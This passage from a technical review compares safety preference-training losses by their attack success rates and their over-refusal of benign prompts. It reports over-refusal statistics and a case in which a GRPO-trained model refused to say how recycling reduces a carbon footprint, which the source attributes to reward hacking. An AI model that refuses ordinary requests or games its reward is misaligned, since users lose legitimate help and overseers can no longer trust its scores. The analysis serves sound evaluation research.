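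All the runs used β = 0.1, so, as in any comparison at equal β, some losses may have trained the model harder than others. The low β also limits what the earlier gradient example can explain. With β = 1, the push against new over-refusals was between 0.7 and 62 times the push towards refusing harmful prompts, depending on the divergence. With β = 0.1, the same example gives ratios between 0.9 and 1.6. The losses in this experiment should therefore have weighted the two errors much more equally, at least early in training.

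### What a low attack success rate can hide

A model that refuses everything has a perfect ASR of 0%, and the robustness score also rewards it. Imagine a 7B model that refuses every request but has learned nothing else, so that its separation stays at the untrained level and counts as zero. If its ToxiGen accuracy matched the DPO model's 45.1%, its score would be

(0 + 100 + 100 + 45.1) / 4 = 61.3

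This is higher than the scores of DPO, KTO, BCO, Jensen–Shannon and KL(chosen ‖ rejected) at 7B.

ASR can mislead even when a model does not refuse everything. In the earlier example with normally distributed clusters, benign look-alikes lay 2 standard deviations from harmful prompts, and the model refused whatever fell beyond a threshold. If the divergences differed only in where they put this threshold, each reported ASR would imply a rate of over-refusal on the look-alikes.

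| Loss, 7B | Reported ASR | Look-alikes refused if only the threshold differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 78.90% | 0.3% |
| KL(chosen ‖ rejected) | 56.50% | 1.5% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 53.96% | 1.8% |
| Chi-squared | 16.24% | 15.5% |
| KL(rejected ‖ chosen) | 8.76% | 26.0% |

The last column is hypothetical. The best divergence could instead have moved the look-alikes further from the harmful requests. At a distance of 3.5 standard deviations, a model with an ASR of 8.76% would refuse only 1.6% of look-alikes, about as few as the KL(chosen ‖ rejected) model in the table. The reported results don't show which case is correct, because the ASR is equally consistent with both and the separation does not involve look-alikes.

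*DOG-DPO* (2026), which selects training pairs for DPO, notes that a model that refuses more prompts of every kind would also have a lower attack success rate. It therefore reports refusals on XSTest's safe prompts, counting a partial refusal as half. *f-GRPO and Beyond* has no such test in its main text or appendices. Its only evidence on benign requests is two sample prompts, one about recycling and one asking what colour the sky is.

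### Why general-ability scores are a poor substitute

The paper reports three tests of general ability. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, MuSR tests reasoning about short narratives, and IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit. A model that refused too much might do worse on them.

On the 7B models trained on pairs, MMLU-Pro scores ranged only from 43.3% to 44.1% across the six divergences, and MuSR scores from 45.8% to 46.3%. IFEval scores varied more. KL(rejected ‖ chosen), which had the lowest ASR, also had the lowest IFEval score, at 51.9% against 56.0% for KL(chosen ‖ rejected). This is the closest the paper comes to evidence that stronger blocking made the models somewhat less helpful.

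The IFEval gap is a weak sign of over-refusal. The two models followed 433 and 467 of the 834 instructions, and this difference of 4.1 points is about 1.7 standard errors, or less if instructions within the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. At 1.5B the order reverses, and KL(rejected ‖ chosen) has the best IFEval score of the six, 40.9%, and the lowest ASR. A model can also lose points on IFEval without refusing anything, for example by ignoring a word limit.

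More importantly, these tests contain few prompts that look dangerous. A model could refuse every question about killing a Python process without lowering its score on any of them. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) report that after they trained Qwen-3 with DPO on safety data, its refusal rate on OR-Bench's benign prompts that look dangerous rose from 1.7% to 34.6%. The usual checks barely changed. Accuracy on MMLU, the older version of MMLU-Pro, went from 69.9% to 70.2%, and helpfulness on ordinary requests, scored from 1 to 5 by a judge model, went from 4.31 to 4.28.

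### The model that would not discuss recycling

The learned reward led to a cruder kind of over-refusal. When asked how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint, the 1.5B model trained with GRPO replied that it could not provide guidance "that violates human rights". It refused a request for fake credit card numbers in similar terms. The hybrid model, which used chi-squared, also refused the credit card request but answered the recycling question.

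Haldar and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward instead of doing what its designers wanted. A reward model trained partly on harmlessness may give a stock refusal a decent score whatever the question. Once refusals are common, GRPO also has trouble reducing them. If the model answers a benign prompt only 2% of the time, 92% of groups of four responses contain no answer, so training on those groups only compares refusals with each other. The hybrid does not have to sample an answer by chance, because the compliance–refusal pairs supply a helpful answer to every benign prompt.

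This GRPO model's scores fit the example in one respect. It followed only 21 of the 834 IFEval instructions (2.5%), yet its MMLU-Pro score of 28.1% was close to the DPO model's 28.7%. This is probably because evaluators often score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the listed options. The model then has no opportunity to refuse, so even blanket refusal can leave its score unchanged.

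A model that refuses everything should have an attack success rate (ASR) near zero, but this one scored 98.0% on AdvBench and 96.6% on SALAD. *f-GRPO and Beyond* does not describe how it judged attacks. A grader that searches for familiar phrases might miss a refusal that begins "I am not providing any content" and count it as a successful attack. Alternatively, the model might refuse plain requests, both harmful and benign, but comply when attacked. Either way, a single pair of replies is weak evidence that the model refuses everything, and the doubt about the grader also applies to the ASR figures for the six divergences.

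### Separating the reward from the divergence

Each divergence has a version for each training signal, so averaging over the six divergences isolates the signal's effect. The table also includes GRPO, which uses the same reward as f-GRPO. All figures are percentages.

| Training signal | SALAD ASR, 7B | IFEval, 7B | SALAD ASR, 1.5B | IFEval, 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs, six divergences | 35.5 | 54.4 | 40.4 | 36.7 |
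| Pairs and reward, six divergences | 31.5 | 53.8 | 44.5 | 35.0 |
| Reward only, six divergences | 57.7 | 46.2 | 65.8 | 29.9 |
| Reward only, GRPO | 66.5 | 46.8 | 96.6 | 2.5 |

At 7B, dropping the pairs and training on the reward alone made the models worse at following instructions and, on the reported figures, less safe. The average IFEval score fell by 8 points, about twice the gap between the best and worst divergences trained on pairs, and the average attack success rate (ASR) rose by 22 points. If the models had mainly learned to refuse everything, the ASR should have fallen.

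However, the reward alone can't explain the recycling refusal. With the same reward model, all six f-GRPO versions at 1.5B kept IFEval scores between 25% and 33%, and GRPO did not collapse at 7B. Something about GRPO on the small model, or about that particular run, must have contributed.

The theory in *f-GRPO and Beyond* suggests the opposite. With the loss versions used in the experiments, the ideal f-GRPO model gives only responses with the highest possible reward, whichever of the six divergences it uses. If the reward wrongly favours refusing the recycling question, all six should lead to refusal. GRPO's ideal model keeps some probability on lower-scoring responses, so it should refuse less.

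One possible reason for the mismatch lies in how f-GRPO weights responses. Within each group, the weight of an above-average response is proportional to

exp(score) / probability of the response

and the weight of a below-average one is proportional to exp(−score) divided by the same probability. Short, formulaic refusals are far more probable than long answers. Suppose the log-probability of a refusal is −15 and that of an answer is −120. Before the scores are taken into account, the answer's weight is e¹⁰⁵ times the refusal's, so f-GRPO hardly pushes the refusal up at all, however well it scores. It may still push the answer down, though, and that could explain why f-GRPO models also lost some ability to follow instructions. This assumes that the code uses whole-response probabilities, as the published formula does. If it is right, f-GRPO avoided blanket refusal because of its weights and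 not because of any of the six divergences.

The same goes for the hybrid. The example uses chi-squared, but at 1.5B the hybrid versions of the other five divergences also scored at least 27.6% on IFEval. The contrast between the two replies about recycling is evidence for keeping preference pairs in the training, but not for preferring chi-squared.

### Preference losses tested on both errors

No published study seems to have varied the divergence in a preference loss and reported both over-refusal and under-refusal. Das and colleagues combine the two in an F1 score, and Han and colleagues compare divergences by win rate. Fu and colleagues report both kinds of error, but for distillation from a teacher model.

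The closest study is by Cherednichenko and Klypa, who compared four preference losses: DPO, SafeDPO, IPO (identity preference optimization) and a new method, Suan. They tested the losses on eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, after giving each model the same basic instruction training. The preference data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels each response as safe or unsafe.

IPO uses the same log-ratios as DPO, but its loss is the squared distance between a fixed target and the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios. Training therefore stops widening the gap once it reaches the target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

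Suan's loss is

L = −log σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) + τ) + β Σ log cosh(½ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))

where the sum covers the two responses. The reference model doesn't appear in the preference term, so Suan pays little attention to pairs that the model already gets right. If the model starts out preferring the safe response by 20 to 1, the weight on that pair is 0.018 with τ = 1, their chosen setting. DPO gives every pair an initial weight of 0.5, apart from the factor β, even if the model needs no further training on it. Cherednichenko and Klypa argue that this surplus training is a source of over-refusal.

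They do not present Suan as a change of divergence, but its penalty is related to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The penalty's gradient multiplies the gradient of each log-probability by (u − 1)/(2(u + 1)), where u = π/π_ref. If the responses came from the trained model, this would be the gradient of KL(reference model ‖ equal mixture of the reference and trained models), one of the two KL terms in the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The match is only approximate because the responses come from a dataset.

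The table shows their results averaged over the eight models. The middle four columns are percentages, and helpfulness is the judge's score, from 1 to 5, on ordinary requests.

| Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | Benign refusals, XSTest | Benign refusals, OR-Bench | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 39.6 | 39.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.31 |
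| IPO | 26.3 | 29.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 4.30 |
| Suan | 11.6 | 10.1 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.37 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1 | 4.3 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 3.15 |
| DPO | 4.8 | 4.1 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 3.93 |

Every loss reduced harmful answers and increased over-refusal, but the trade-off between the two varied widely. Compared with IPO, Suan more than halved the harmful answers on both tests with almost no extra over-refusal. Compared with Suan, DPO produced 7 fewer harmful answers per hundred HarmBench prompts but 28 more refusals per hundred OR-Bench prompts. A loss that blocks more harmful requests does not have to refuse more benign ones, although the two losses that blocked the most harmful requests also refused the most benign ones.

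SafeDPO's low rate of harmful answers calls for some caution because its helpfulness score fell by more than a point. A model can give fewer harmful answers because its replies are garbled, which also makes them useless. Cherednichenko and Klypa warn that attack success rate (ASR) means little when a model's text quality collapses, as it did for DPO on Llama-3.1 with β = 0.01.

The comparison also favours Suan because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned it, partly on XSTest, where they also reported its results, but used default settings for the other methods. When they varied β for Suan, DPO and SafeDPO on Llama-3.1, Suan had the lowest over-refusal at every value tested. They did not include IPO in that test, so a different setting might narrow the gap between IPO and Suan. They also used only 100 of XSTest's safe prompts, too few to distinguish Suan from IPO on that benchmark, though their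 OR-Bench set had 1,320.

DPO left the fewest harmful answers in this table, but in *f-GRPO and Beyond* it blocked the fewest SALAD attacks of any pair-trained method at 7B. The two comparisons use different tests, starting models and training pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF labels responses as safe or unsafe, and a needless refusal counts as safe, so the labels give DPO no reason to avoid it. In compliance–refusal data, a needless refusal is the rejected response. This gives some reason to hope that KL(rejected ‖ chosen) and chi-squared achieved their low attack success rates on the 7B model without over-refusing as much as DPO did here.
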